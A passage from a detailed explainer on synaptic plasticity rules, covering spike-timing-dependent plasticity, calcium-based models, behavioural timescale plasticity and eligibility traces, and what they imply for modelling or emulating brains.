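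This is spike-timing-dependent plasticity, or STDP. Let Δ*t* be the time from the arrival of the input to the receiving neuron's spike, so that a positive Δ*t* means the sender went first. The pair-based STDP rule is then:

Δ*w*/*w* = *A*<sub>+</sub> e<sup>−Δ*t*/*τ*<sub>+</sub></sup> if Δ*t* > 0

Δ*w*/*w* = −*A*<sub>−</sub> e<sup>−|Δ*t*|/*τ*<sub>−</sub></sup> if Δ*t* < 0

The amplitudes *A*<sub>+</sub> and *A*<sub>−</sub> are the largest possible strengthening and weakening, and the time constants *τ*<sub>+</sub> and *τ*<sub>−</sub> set how fast each effect fades as the time between the spikes grows. In *Synaptic Modification by Correlated Activity*, Bi and Poo (2001) fitted these curves to their data and obtained an amplitude of 0.777 and a time constant of 16.8 ms for strengthening, and 0.273 and 33.7 ms for weakening. The amplitudes describe the total change after all 60 pairs.

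If the receiving neuron fires 10 ms after the input each time, the change is 0.777 × e<sup>−10/16.8</sup> = 0.777 × 0.551 = 0.43, so the synapse ends up 43% stronger. If it fires 10 ms before the input, the change is −0.273 × e<sup>−10/33.7</sup> = −0.273 × 0.743 = −0.20, so the synapse ends up 20% weaker. Each neuron fires the same number of spikes at the same rate in both cases, so the difference comes from the order of firing.

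These constants are less certain than their decimal places suggest. Bi and Wang (2002), in *Temporal asymmetry in spike timing-dependent synaptic plasticity*, fitted the same kind of curve to the same experiment and got 0.86, 0.25, 19 ms and 34 ms. With these values, the 10 ms example gives +51% instead of +43%, and the reverse order gives −19%.

A simulation also needs the effect of a single pair, which the experiment did not measure. Bi and Poo assumed that each pair multiplies the strength by the same factor, and calculated a maximum change of about +0.96% or −0.53% per pair. This conversion changes the predicted result. If each pair at 10 ms strengthens the synapse by about 0.53%, 60 pairs compound to an increase of 37%, not 43%. If the pairing went on for ten minutes instead of one, the synapse would become about 24 times as strong.

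In Bi and Poo's cultures, connections that were already strong hardly strengthened, while weakening did not depend on starting strength. Connections onto inhibitory neurons did not change, whatever the order of the spikes. The pair-based formula accounts for neither starting strength nor the type of receiving cell, so a modeller has to add an upper limit on strength and choose which synapses the rule applies to.

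### Spike triplets, firing rate and voltage

Neurons in a living brain rarely fire in isolated pairs, and the pair rule can fail with as few as three spikes. Bi and Wang tested two patterns of three spikes, each 10 ms apart: receiver-sender-receiver and sender-receiver-sender. Each pattern contains one strengthening pair and one weakening pair, so the pair rule predicts the same result for both. However, the first pattern strengthened the synapse by 32%, while the second had no significant effect.

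Firing rate causes a similar problem. In slices of visual cortex, when the sender fires 10 ms before the receiver, nothing much happens if the pairs come slowly, but the synapse strengthens when they come quickly. The reverse order weakens the synapse at low rates and strengthens it at high ones. The pair rule can't do this. If two neurons fire at random and independently, it gives an average change of:

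d*w*/d*t* = *x* *y* (*a*<sub>+</sub>*τ*<sub>+</sub> − *a*<sub>−</sub>*τ*<sub>−</sub>)

Here *a*<sub>+</sub> and *a*<sub>−</sub> are the amplitudes for a single pair. The bracket does not depend on the firing rates. With Bi and Poo's constants it is 0.16 − 0.18, which is negative, so the synapse would weaken at every firing rate, and faster at higher ones.

In 2006, Pfister and Gerstner proposed a triplet rule that fixes both problems. Each neuron leaves a trace that jumps by one at every spike and then fades. The sender's trace is *r*. The receiver has a fast trace, *o*<sub>1</sub>, and a slower one, *o*<sub>2</sub>, which lasts long enough to carry over from one spike to the next. The strength changes only when a spike occurs:

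- When the sender fires, *w* changes by −*a*<sub>−</sub>*o*<sub>1</sub>.
- When the receiver fires, *w* changes by +*r*(*a*<sub>+</sub> + *b* *o*<sub>2</sub>).

The new term is *b* *o*<sub>2</sub>. It adds extra strengthening if the receiver has also fired recently. That happens in Bi and Wang's first pattern and not in their second, and it happens more often at high rates. The rule also links spike timing to the BCM rule. For neurons that fire at random and independently, and with *a*<sub>+</sub> set to zero, as the data from visual cortex allow, the average change is:

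d*w*/d*t* = *b* *τ*<sub>+</sub> *τ*<sub>s</sub> *x* *y* (*y* − *θ*), where *θ* = *a*<sub>−</sub>*τ*<sub>−</sub> / (*b* *τ*<sub>+</sub> *τ*<sub>s</sub>)

Here *τ*<sub>s</sub> is the time constant of the slow trace. This is the BCM equation with a fixed threshold. To make the threshold slide, a modeller must also let *a*<sub>−</sub> depend on the neuron's average activity.

The triplet rule still treats the receiver's spike as the event that matters. Yet experimenters can produce LTP by holding the receiving neuron at a raised voltage while they stimulate its input. In 2010, Clopath and colleagues therefore replaced the receiver's spikes with its voltage, *v*:

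d*w*/d*t* = −*a*<sub>−</sub> *X* [*v*<sub>1</sub> − *θ*<sub>−</sub>]<sub>+</sub> + *a*<sub>+</sub> *r* [*v* − *θ*<sub>+</sub>]<sub>+</sub> [*v*<sub>2</sub> − *θ*<sub>−</sub>]<sub>+</sub>

*X* is the sender's spike train, which is zero except at the moment of a spike. *v*<sub>1</sub> and *v*<sub>2</sub> are running averages of the receiver's recent voltage. Square brackets with a plus sign mean that a negative value counts as zero. The first term weakens the synapse if the sender fires when the receiver's voltage has recently been above a low threshold, *θ*<sub>−</sub>. The second strengthens it if the sender has fired recently, the receiver's voltage has been raised for a while, and that voltage is now above a much higher threshold, *θ*<sub>+</sub>. The voltage usually reaches *θ*<sub>+</sub> through a spike, but the rule doesn't require one.

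The rule depends on the voltage at the synapse, which can differ greatly from the voltage in the cell body. A spike shrinks as it travels back along a dendrite, so the same pair of spikes can strengthen a synapse near the cell body and weaken one far out. Point neurons cannot represent this difference because they have a single voltage. *Unifying Long-Term Plasticity Rules for Excitatory Synapses by Modeling Dendrites* describes a rule that runs in a realistic dendritic tree and reproduces the effects of timing, rate and location with one set of mechanisms. This rule requires a simulated dendrite for every neuron.

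### The calcium-threshold model

Calcium is an obvious candidate for a single quantity behind all these effects, since spikes, rates and voltage all change how much of it enters the synapse. Graupner and Brunel (2012), in *Calcium-based plasticity model explains sensitivity of synaptic changes to spike pattern*, built a simple rule on that idea. Their calcium level *c* jumps by *C*<sub>post</sub> whenever the receiver fires and by *C*<sub>pre</sub> a few milliseconds after the sender fires, and then it fades with time constant *τ*<sub>Ca</sub>. The state of the synapse is a number *ρ* between 0 (weak) and 1 (strong), and *w* rises in proportion to it:

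*τ* d*ρ*/d*t* = −*ρ*(1 − *ρ*)(½ − *ρ*) + *γ*<sub>p</sub>(1 − *ρ*)Θ[*c* − *θ*<sub>p</sub>] − *γ*<sub>d</sub>*ρ*Θ[*c* − *θ*<sub>d</sub>] + noise

The function Θ equals 1 when the quantity in its brackets is zero or more, and 0 otherwise. While calcium is above the potentiation threshold *θ*<sub>p</sub>, *ρ* moves up at a rate set by *γ*<sub>p</sub>. While calcium is above the lower depression threshold *θ*<sub>d</sub>, *ρ* also moves down at a rate set by *γ*<sub>d</sub>. The first term acts over minutes, and afterwards it carries *ρ* up to 1 if it is above one half and down to 0 if it is below. The noise represents the randomness of neurotransmitter release and of the channels.

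The outcome depends on how long calcium stays above each threshold. The figures below use the parameters for a typical STDP curve from a corrected supplement by Graupner and Brunel (2015), *A calcium-based plasticity model explains sensitivity of synaptic changes to spike pattern*. The parameters are *C*<sub>pre</sub> = 1, *C*<sub>post</sub> = 2, *θ*<sub>d</sub> = 1, *θ*<sub>p</sub> = 1.3 and *τ*<sub>Ca</sub> = 20 ms, with rates *γ*<sub>d</sub> = 200 and *γ*<sub>p</sub> ≈ 322. The last column shows the value towards which repeated pairs push *ρ*.

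| Spikes | Peak calcium | Time above *θ*<sub>d</sub> | Time above *θ*<sub>p</sub> | *ρ* moves towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far apart | 2.0 | 13.9 ms | 8.6 ms | 0.50 |
| Sender first, by 10 ms | 2.7 | 23.3 ms | 18.0 ms | 0.55 |
| Receiver first, by 10 ms | 2.0 | 23.4 ms | 12.9 ms | 0.47 |

When the spikes are far apart, strengthening and weakening cancel. When they are 10 ms apart, calcium stays above the depression threshold for almost exactly the same time whichever neuron fires first, but it stays above the potentiation threshold 5 ms longer if the sender fires first, which tips the synapse towards the strong state. Peak calcium alone would not predict the result, because the peak is the same when the spikes are far apart, which leaves the synapse unchanged, and when the receiver fires first, which weakens it.

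Graupner and Brunel obtained ten differently shaped STDP curves by changing the calcium jumps and thresholds, and experimenters had already seen most of these shapes. They also fitted the model to experiments on firing rate. At high rates, calcium from one pair has not faded when the next arrives, so it stays above the potentiation threshold for longer. Beyond about 29 pairs a second, the synapse strengthens whichever neuron fires first. Cutting *C*<sub>post</sub> to 30% of its value, roughly what happens far out on a dendrite, turned strengthening into weakening without any other adjustment.

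Graupner and Brunel argue that the triplet and voltage rules only describe the data, whereas their own parameters correspond to things an experimenter could manipulate, such as calcium entry. This is an advantage, but their model also makes simplifications. It adds up the calcium from the two neurons, although NMDA receptors admit much more when both fire together. They got a similar STDP curve from a version that includes this effect. The model also assumes that a synapse has only two lasting states, which some experiments support, and they say they could easily allow more. A more awkward result is that very fast firing of the receiving neuron strengthens the synapse in the model even if the sending neuron is silent. They suggest that fast trains of spikes may fail to spread back into real dendrites, which would prevent this.

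### Different synapses, different numbers

Within one preparation, these experiments settle a good deal. The order of spikes matters over tens of milliseconds, the firing rate can override the order, and calcium in the receiving neuron is a crucial link between activity and change. But the shape of the STDP curve differs from one type of synapse to another. Bi and Poo collected examples in their 2001 review:

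| Synapse | Receiver fires after sender | Receiver fires before sender |
|---|---|---|
| Rat hippocampal neurons in a dish | Strengthens | Weakens |
| Hippocampal slice, area CA1 | Strengthens up to about 15 ms, then weakens up to about 20 ms | Weakens |
| Between layer 4 neurons in rat cortex | Weakens | Weakens |
| Cerebellum-like region of an electric fish | Weakens | Strengthens |

A modeller who applied the curve from the first row to the electric fish would get the direction of every change wrong. How pairs combine also varies between synapses. Bi and Wang note that in layer 5 of the visual cortex, strengthening pairs seem to outweigh weakening ones, while in layers 2 and 3, the earlier pair suppresses the later one.

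The calcium model can fit many of these cases, but Graupner and Brunel had to adjust nine parameters for each set of experiments. The value of *C*<sub>post</sub> was 0.28 for slices of hippocampus, 1.76 for hippocampal neurons in a dish and 1.24 for slices of cortex. The time constant *τ* was 688, 34 and 346 seconds, in the same order. The first two sets both come from the hippocampus, so some of the difference between them may be due to how the experimenters kept the tissue alive, not to the synapses themselves. In hippocampal slices, a single spike from each neuron only weakened the connection, and strengthening it required a burst of two spikes in the receiver. In the dish, a single spike from each neuron was enough to strengthen it.

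There may be fewer rules than this variety suggests. Chindemi, Abdellah and colleagues, in *A calcium-based plasticity model for predicting long-term potentiation and depression*, simulated connections between pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex. They found that one set of plasticity parameters could reproduce the available experimental results for several types of connection, once the model included each cell's shape, the placement of its synapses and their physiology. If that holds widely, a modeller could use one rule for a large class of synapses and get much of the variation from anatomy. But experimenters have measured plasticity between only a few types of pyramidal cell, so there are few cases to test the model against. The model also doesn't cover the weakening between layer 4 neurons or the reversed curve in the electric fish.

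Dorman and Blackwell (2022) point out in *Synaptic Plasticity Is Predicted by Spatiotemporal Firing Rate Patterns* that most of the data also come from tissue in a dish or a slice, with spike patterns that the experimenter repeats exactly. Bi and Poo worked at room temperature, on cells from embryos, in a bath with more calcium than the fluid around neurons in a living brain. Their constants are among the most widely used in models of learning, but they were measured at synapses that had never been part of a working brain.

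## Do the same rules hold in a living animal that is learning?

One easily corrected difference between a brain slice and a living brain is the calcium level around the neurons. The fluid around a living rodent's neurons contains about 1.3 millimoles of calcium per litre (mM), but experimenters usually bathe slices in fluid with 2 to 3 mM because the extra calcium makes recordings more stable. Spikes change a synapse largely through the calcium they let into the receiving neuron, so rules measured in slices might fail at the natural level.

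### Spike timing at natural calcium levels

Inglebert, Aljadeff and colleagues (2020), in *Synaptic plasticity rules with physiological calcium levels*, tested this in slices of rat hippocampus. They recorded from pyramidal cells in an area called CA1 and stimulated the axons that reach them from a neighbouring area, CA3. About once every three seconds they paired one input with one spike in the receiving cell, 100 times with the input first and 150 times with the spike first. The interval was between 5 and 25 milliseconds. They measured the connection again 15 to 25 minutes later, with these average results (*n* is the number of recordings):

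| Calcium in the bath | Sender first | Receiver first |
|---|---|---|
| 3 mM | +24% (*n* = 14) | −32% (*n* = 10) |
| 2.5 mM | +47% (*n* = 6) | −10% (*n* = 5) |
| 1.8 mM | −27% (*n* = 13) | −29% (*n* = 11) |
| 1.5 mM | no significant change (*n* = 6) | no significant change (*n* = 5) |
| 1.3 mM | no significant change (*n* = 13) | no significant change (*n* = 13) |

The familiar STDP curve appeared only at calcium levels higher than those in the living rodent hippocampus, which stay below 1.8 mM. With Bi and Poo's constants, the pair rule predicts that 100 spike pairs, with the sending neuron firing 10 ms before the receiving one, will strengthen a synapse by about 70%, but at 1.3 mM calcium the average change was zero.

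Graupner and Brunel's calcium-threshold model predicts this sequence. With less calcium outside the cell, less enters with each spike. The calcium peak first fails to reach the upper threshold, so the synapse can only weaken, and then fails to reach the lower threshold too.

Stronger activity brought the changes back. At 1.8 mM, three receiver spikes after each input strengthened the connection by 16%, and four strengthened it by 35%. At 1.3 mM, three spikes did not strengthen it, but pairing ten times a second restored the classical pattern. The connection strengthened by 29% when the sender fired first and weakened by 25% when the receiver did (*n* = 9 for each).

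Inglebert and colleagues could not fit their results at all the external calcium concentrations at once with a model that simply adds up the calcium from the two neurons, but they could after adding a term for joint firing. Calcium from one neuron alone decays with a time constant of 18 ms, while the extra calcium from joint firing decays with a time constant of 129 ms, so it builds up when pairs follow each other quickly. They fitted this model to slow pairings, and it correctly predicted the pairing rate at which weakening gives way to strengthening.

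If these results hold in the animal, most joint firing leaves synapses unchanged. CA3 and CA1 cells in resting rats fire single spikes about 80% of the time and bursts about 20%, so if the two cells fire independently, both produce a single spike in 64% (0.8 × 0.8) of their coincidences. Stored memories would then be safer from background activity than standard STDP models suggest. Wang's *A nonlinear shot noise model for calcium-based synaptic plasticity* starts from the same problem, that network models with STDP predict the hippocampus's response to a place should change much faster than it does.

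Chindemi and colleagues knew of no plasticity experiments in the neocortex, the brain's outer sheet, at the calcium level of a living brain, so they set the calcium around their simulated cells to 1.2 mM. The synaptic changes shrank, and synapses strengthened only when neurons fired at 30 spikes a second or more.

Inglebert and colleagues still used brain slices, from rats two to three weeks old, and chose which spikes to trigger. To learn which activity changes synapses in a living animal, researchers had to record from neurons while the animal was behaving.

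### One event and several seconds

Many neurons in the hippocampus, called place cells, fire when the animal is in one particular part of its surroundings, called the cell's place field. In 2017, Bittner and colleagues reported how a CA1 neuron can acquire a place field almost at once.

Researchers recorded the voltage inside CA1 cells of mice that ran laps on a treadmill with their heads held still. The cells showed no preference for any location until they had a plateau potential, an event in which calcium channels in the dendrites keep the voltage high for a few hundred milliseconds and the cell fires a burst. Seven cells did this spontaneously, and the researchers produced plateaus in 20 others by injecting current. On later laps, the cells fired around the place where the plateau had happened. In the spontaneous cases, this change took plateaus on an average of only 1.4 laps.

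No rule based on coincident spikes can explain the result. The rise in voltage that marks the new place field began, on average, at a point the mouse had passed 3.8 seconds before the plateau. The cell had hardly fired there, and its voltage had not risen. So the synapses active there grew stronger without having helped to make the cell fire.

If the rule covers a fixed stretch of time, a mouse that runs faster on the lap with the plateau should end up with a wider place field, because it covers more track in that time. Bittner and colleagues found this relation, with a slope of about 2.5 seconds. Once a field had formed, the mouse's speed made no difference to its width.

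They then reproduced the effect in slices from adult mice, using 58 neurons. They paired ten quick stimuli to the input with a 300 ms plateau and did this only five times. When the two coincided, the connection became about 3.1 times as strong. The effect faded with the interval *t* roughly as follows:

*w*<sub>after</sub> / *w*<sub>before</sub> ≈ 1 + 2.1 e<sup>−*t*/*τ*</sup>

The time constant *τ* is 1.31 seconds if the input comes before the plateau and 0.69 seconds if it comes after. The formula gives that an input 0.75 seconds before the plateau becomes 2.2 times as strong, and the measured value was 2.16. An input two seconds before the plateau ends up about 1.5 times as strong, and an input two seconds after it ends up about 1.1 times as strong.

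This is behavioural timescale synaptic plasticity, or BTSP. *Entorhinal cortex directs learning-related changes in CA1 representations* offers evidence that it also occurs without an experimenter injecting current. On the mice's first day in a new environment, silent CA1 neurons gained place fields in a single lap. The width of the new fields depended on running speed, as BTSP predicts.

The plateaus depend on input that the far ends of the CA1 cell's dendrites receive from the entorhinal cortex, a region that sends signals to the hippocampus. *A simple model for Behavioral Time Scale Synaptic Plasticity (BTSP)* therefore treats the plateau as a gate that another brain region opens, and warns against reading BTSP as STDP on a longer timescale. In STDP, the spikes of both neurons determine how the synapse changes, whereas the receiving neuron's ordinary spikes have no such role in BTSP.

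### Weak synapses strengthen and strong ones weaken

A rule that only strengthened synapses would soon leave every CA1 cell firing everywhere. In *Bidirectional synaptic plasticity rapidly modifies hippocampal representations*, Milstein and colleagues (2021) tested what a plateau does to a cell that already has a place field. They induced plateaus at a second location on a circular track, running the procedure 26 times in 24 neurons. In most cases the field moved towards that location, and its new peak was on average 20 cm from where the plateau had occurred. Inputs active near the plateau had strengthened, while inputs active within the old field, typically two to six seconds from the plateau, had weakened.

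The weakening within an old field could be due to the cell's high voltage there or to the synapses active there already being strong. Milstein and colleagues tested these explanations by injecting current. They raised the voltage of eight silent cells by about 10 mV during the procedure, which made the cells fire, but the plateau still caused only strengthening. In five place cells they lowered the voltage within the old field, which cut firing there from about 11 spikes a second to almost none, but the synapses still weakened. A synapse's existing strength therefore seems to determine whether it strengthens or weakens. However, current injected at the cell body only loosely controls the voltage in a distant spine, and a much larger drop in voltage did reduce the strengthening.

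Their model gives each synapse a rule of this form:

d*w*/d*t* = *k*<sub>+</sub>*q*<sub>+</sub>(*w*<sub>max</sub> − *w*) − *k*<sub>−</sub>*q*<sub>−</sub>*w*

The constants *k*<sub>+</sub> and *k*<sub>−</sub> are learning rates, and *w*<sub>max</sub> is the greatest possible strength. The input leaves a slowly fading signal at its synapse, and the plateau leaves another throughout the cell. Both *q*<sub>+</sub> and *q*<sub>−</sub> grow with the overlap of the two signals. A weak synapse has more room to grow and less to lose, so it strengthens, and a strong one tends to weaken. Repeated plateaus at the same spot drive each synapse towards a strength at which the two terms cancel:

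*w*\* = *w*<sub>max</sub> *P* / (*P* + *D*)

*P* and *D* are the totals of *k*<sub>+</sub>*q*<sub>+</sub> and *k*<sub>−</sub>*q*<sub>−</sub> over one event. As an example with invented numbers, suppose *w*<sub>max</sub> is 4. If *P* equals *D* for an input active during the plateau, its synapse moves toward a strength of 2. If *P* is a seventh of *D* for an input active three seconds earlier, its synapse moves toward 0.5. If both synapses start at 1, the first strengthens and the second weakens.

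This works only if weakening sets in at a smaller overlap than strengthening does. If *q*<sub>+</sub> and *q*<sub>−</sub> were both proportional to the overlap, the ratio of *P* to *D* would be the same at every interval, and all synapses would approach the same strength. The model is also stable on its own, whereas the simple Hebbian rule needs a correction such as the sliding threshold of the BCM rule.

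### The molecular trigger

Something at the synapse has to keep a record for several seconds that an input arrived. CaMKII, an enzyme that helps to start ordinary LTP, was an obvious candidate because it can stay active after the calcium has gone. *A critical role for CaMKII in behavioral timescale synaptic plasticity* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports a profound deficit in BTSP in mice with a mutation that makes the enzyme switch off sooner.

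Jain, Nakahata and colleagues (2024), in *Dendritic, delayed, stochastic CaMKII activation in behavioural time scale plasticity*, then looked for the enzyme's activity directly. In slices, they used a laser to release glutamate at a single dendritic spine five times, one second apart, and 0.75 seconds later injected current into the cell for 300 ms. The response at that spine grew by 90% (*n* = 26), while neighbouring spines did not change (*n* = 17). Reversing the order had about the same effect.

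A fluorescent sensor detected no CaMKII activity during the pairing. The activity came later, at an unpredictable time but most often 30 to 40 seconds after the pairing, and it spread through the dendrite instead of staying at the stimulated spine. It appeared in 79% of 82 dendrites, and less often in dendrites without the pairing. Jain and colleagues inhibited the strengthening by using light to block CaMKII 15 to 30 seconds after the pairing.

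So the enzyme is necessary, but it is probably not the record of which synapse was active. That record must last tens of seconds, far longer than the few seconds within which input and plateau must occur. If only the average outcome matters, a modeller could leave out this biochemistry and use Milstein's equation. But the delayed step is partly random, so an equation without it would miss any variation this causes from one event to the next.

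### What the long window requires of a model

An STDP simulation has to store each neuron's activity for a few tens of milliseconds, and a BTSP simulation for several seconds. A sending neuron that fires five times a second produces, on average, only 0.2 spikes within 20 ms either side of a given moment, but 30 within a six-second window. In Milstein's model, the fading signal depends only on the input, so a modeller could store one value for each sending neuron if all its synapses behaved alike. But real synapses often fail to release neurotransmitter when a spike arrives, and they fail independently of one another. A model that includes these failures needs a separate value for every synapse, which takes far more memory.

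The model must also produce the plateaus. The Shiu model of the fly uses point neurons, which have no dendrites where a plateau could arise, so a modeller using such neurons for a hippocampus would need an extra rule for when plateaus occur.

Errors in simulating plateaus also matter more than errors in simulating spike pairs. With Bi and Poo's constants, one pair of spikes changes a synapse by less than 1%, so missing a few pairs hardly affects a simulation. One plateau can give a cell a place field or move the one it had. An emulation that produced one plateau too many, or produced one at the wrong moment, would remember something different from the original.

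Place fields shift a little from lap to lap. In *Synaptic plasticity rules driving representational shifting in the hippocampus*, Madar, Jiang and colleagues compared the shifts in mice exploring familiar and new environments with those in simulated place cells under different plasticity rules. BTSP explained the shifts better than STDP, provided that the events that trigger BTSP were rare, though more frequent in new environments.

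Other regions can influence how quickly these maps change. In *The dentate gyrus controls hippocampal representational drift*, GoodSmith, Madar and colleagues (2025) inhibited the granule cells, which lie upstream of CA3 and CA1, while mice revisited familiar virtual environments. The CA1 map drifted much less. Even with a perfect rule for CA1 synapses, an emulation would therefore get the drift wrong if its granule cells were wrong.

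### Two rules in one neuron

BTSP experiments mostly infer changes in synapses from the voltage of the whole cell. Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama (2025) instead watched individual synapses in living mice. *Different parts of the same neuron learn in different ways, study finds* (Dolan, 2025) describes the experiment. Over two weeks, the mice learned to press a lever for water when they heard a tone, and became faster and more consistent.

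Meanwhile, the researchers repeatedly imaged pyramidal cells in layer 2/3 of the motor cortex, which helps control movement. One fluorescent sensor showed when glutamate arrived at a synapse. Another measured calcium in the receiving neuron, which rises when the neuron fires. This let them compare each synapse's input with that of its neighbours and with the firing of the whole cell.

The researchers imaged two parts of each neuron: the apical dendrites, which extend towards the surface of the brain, and the basal dendrites, which branch out near the cell body. Basal synapses tended to strengthen if their input coincided with the neuron's own spikes, as Hebb would have expected. Apical synapses tended to strengthen if they were active at the same time as nearby synapses, whether or not the neuron fired. The strengthened synapses were clustered on the apical dendrites but not on the basal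 ones. Most of the strengthening happened in the first days of training.

The researchers then suppressed the firing of some neurons. This reduced the strengthening of basal synapses but did not affect plasticity in the apical dendrites, according to the abstract reprinted in Carboncopies Foundation's *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules across dendritic compartments* (2025).

The evidence is stronger for the basal rule than for the apical one, because suppressing the neuron's spikes, the supposed cause, reduced the effect. For the apical rule, the test shows only that the spikes are unnecessary. The link to neighbouring synapses is a correlation, and some other signal could both accompany clustered input and cause the strengthening. The study also covers only one type of neuron in one region of the mouse brain. Daniel Tornero of the University of Barcelona, in Science Media Centre Spain's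 *Synapses in individual neurons do not follow a single strategy during learning*, cautioned that the process might differ somewhat in humans.

In UC San Diego's *Groundbreaking Study Uncovers How Our Brain Learns*, Wright says that researchers typically treat plasticity as uniform within the brain. This assumption matters for an emulation. Suppose neuron A makes two synapses on neuron B, one apical and one basal. If A often fires together with B while the neighbours of A's apical synapse are silent, only the basal synapse grows. If A fires together with those neighbours while B is silent, only the apical synapse grows. A model that stores one strength for the whole connection, as the Shiu model does, cannot represent either outcome.

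Other experiments also show that plasticity differs between parts of a cell. Jain and colleagues' BTSP protocol nearly doubled the response at spines on the nearer apical dendrites of CA1 cells, but had no significant effect on basal dendrites (*n* = 10) or on apical dendrites more than 200 micrometres from the cell body (*n* = 8). The delayed CaMKII activity still appeared in basal dendrites, so it is not enough on its own to strengthen a synapse.

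*Plasticity of olfactory bulb inputs mediated by dendritic NMDA-spikes* reports that in the piriform cortex, which processes smells, spike-timing pairings strengthened synapses on basal dendrites but left inputs from the olfactory bulb unchanged. The bulb inputs did strengthen with NMDA spikes, which are local electrical events in a dendrite.

How plasticity is divided among a neuron's dendrites may vary from region to region. Godenzini, Shai and Palmer (2022), in *Dendritic Compartmentalization of Learning-Related Plasticity*, trained mice to fear a sound and recorded from layer 2/3 pyramidal cells in the auditory cortex. The calcium response to the sound grew in the tuft, the outermost part of the apical dendrites, but not in the basal dendrites. They measured stretches of dendrite, whose responses can change even if the synapses there do not, for example when inhibition drops.

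### Different windows in different cells

Timing differs most clearly in the cerebellum. Purkinje cells are the output neurons of its outer layer, the cerebellar cortex. Each one receives many weak inputs from parallel fibres and one strong input from a climbing fibre, which is thought to signal errors. When the climbing fibre fires, parallel fibre synapses that were active at the right time weaken.

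In 2016, Suvrathan, Payne and Raymond measured how the interval between parallel-fibre and climbing-fibre firing affects plasticity in the cerebellum. In the flocculus, a part of the cerebellum that adjusts the reflex keeping the eyes steady as the head turns, synapses changed most when the parallel fibres fired about 120 ms before the climbing fibre. Visual error signals take about that long to reach the flocculus, so the rule acts on the synapses of fibres that were active when the error occurred. In the vermis, a part with many functions, the most effective interval differed between Purkinje cells. Although the synapses in both regions are of the same anatomical type, a model that used the flocculus's interval for all of them would change the wrong synapses in many cells of the vermis.

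The direction of change in the cerebellum depends on conditions too. In the textbook account, high calcium weakens parallel fibre synapses and moderate calcium strengthens them, the reverse of the account for the hippocampus. Bouvier and colleagues (2018), in *Cerebellar learning using perturbations*, used a theory of how the cerebellum learns to derive rules nearly opposite to the textbook ones. They tested these rules with 1.5 mM calcium, intact inhibition and more scattered inputs than usual. Inglebert and colleagues cite the work as showing that natural calcium levels profoundly alter the rules at this synapse.

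Millisecond timing does matter in at least some connections of the living hippocampus. In *Wired together, change together*, experimenters induced precise spike patterns in pyramidal cells and the inhibitory neurons they excite, which lastingly changed how well spikes passed from one to the other. BTSP, which works over seconds, concerns the connections between pyramidal cells. The study suggests that the two kinds of connection may differ. Another explanation it offers is that a long plateau in an intact brain always overlaps with other activity, which might include precisely timed spikes.

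Two brain regions can behave similarly but have different plasticity. Place fields exist outside the hippocampus, for example in the retrosplenial cortex. As a mouse repeats a route, CA1 place fields shift backwards along it, which researchers usually attribute to plasticity. *Place field dynamics in retrosplenial cortex compared to hippocampus* found a much smaller shift in retrosplenial fields on a familiar route, and no significant shift on a new one.

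### What "one rule per neuron" gets wrong

Adjusting constants cannot fix a model that assigns one rule to each neuron and uses the neuron's own spikes as the postsynaptic term. In CA1, a plateau potential can determine whether a synapse changes, and in the apical dendrites of the motor cortex the activity of nearby synapses seems to do so. The term *post* in the general plasticity rule therefore has to describe conditions in the stretch of dendrite around the synapse. To compute it, the model needs the synapse's position and its neighbours as well as the identity of the two neurons. A connectome contains that information, but reducing the connectome to a table of synapse counts loses it.

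A single calcium-threshold mechanism could look like different rules in different places if spikes spread easily into basal dendrites and poorly into apical ones, so the brain need not have thousands of unrelated rules. Inglebert and colleagues suggest that a calcium-based model might cover plateaus as well as spikes, since a plateau lets in a lot of calcium. The delayed CaMKII activity is harder to fit into such a model, because the models in use have no step that happens half a minute after the event. The cerebellar windows are also hard to fit, since calcium from a parallel fibre would have to leave some trace that peaks 120 ms later in one cell and at another time in its neighbour.

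Researchers have tested too few cases to say how widely one mechanism would apply. *Synaptic plasticity through a naturalistic lens* points out that most known rules describe a whole pathway, averaged over many synapses, and concern excitatory or long-range neurons. Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama found two rules in one cell only because they could observe single synapses, which few experiments in living animals have done.

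## What else decides whether a synapse changes and whether the change lasts?

A mouse that presses a lever for water gets the water a second or more later. By then, the spikes that produced the press are over, and under a rule like STDP they have already had their effect. Yet the mouse learns that pressing the lever brings water. Something must mark the synapses that took part so that a later signal can act on them. In the general plasticity rule, the later signal is *m*, and the mark is part of the hidden state *h*.

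### Three-factor rules

Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues (2018), in *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales*, write the standard model as two equations:

d*e*/d*t* = *η* *f*(pre) *g*(post) − *e*/*τ*<sub>e</sub>

d*w*/d*t* = *e*(*t*) × *M*(*t*)

Joint activity of the two neurons raises the eligibility trace *e*, which then fades with time constant *τ*<sub>e</sub>. The strength changes only if the third factor, *M*, is present while the trace remains. If *M* is negative, a positive trace weakens the synapse. In models of reward learning, *M* is usually the reward received minus the reward expected, and brief bursts of dopamine behave much like this difference. Surprise or novelty could also serve as *M*. The axons that release dopamine branch widely, so many synapses receive the same *M*, and their traces determine which ones change.

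The trace must last until the reward arrives, but fade quickly enough to favour recent actions over earlier ones. Gerstner and colleagues imagine a baby who grasps a bottle at the third attempt. Suppose the attempts come three, two and one seconds before the milk. If *τ*<sub>e</sub> is 1 second, 5%, 14% and 37% of the three traces remain when the milk arrives, so the successful movement gets most of the credit. If *τ*<sub>e</sub> is 10 seconds, 74%, 82% and 90% remain, and the failed attempts get almost as much credit as the successful one. If *τ*<sub>e</sub> is 0.1 seconds, almost nothing remains of any trace. Theorists therefore expected traces of about 0.2 to 2 seconds for simple actions, long before anyone had measured one in a mammal.

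### How late the signal can arrive

Yagishita and colleagues measured this in slices of the striatum, a region deep in the brain that helps to select actions and receives a lot of dopamine. They used a laser to release glutamate at a single spine, made the cell fire three spikes immediately afterwards, and repeated this ten times in one second. They used flashes of light to make nearby axons release dopamine at a chosen moment. They reported in *A critical time window for dopamine actions on the structural plasticity* (2014) that, after 15 rounds, the spine had grown only if the dopamine came 0.3 to 2 seconds after the glutamate. An enzyme in the thin dendrites ends this period by rapidly breaking down the messenger molecule through which dopamine acts.

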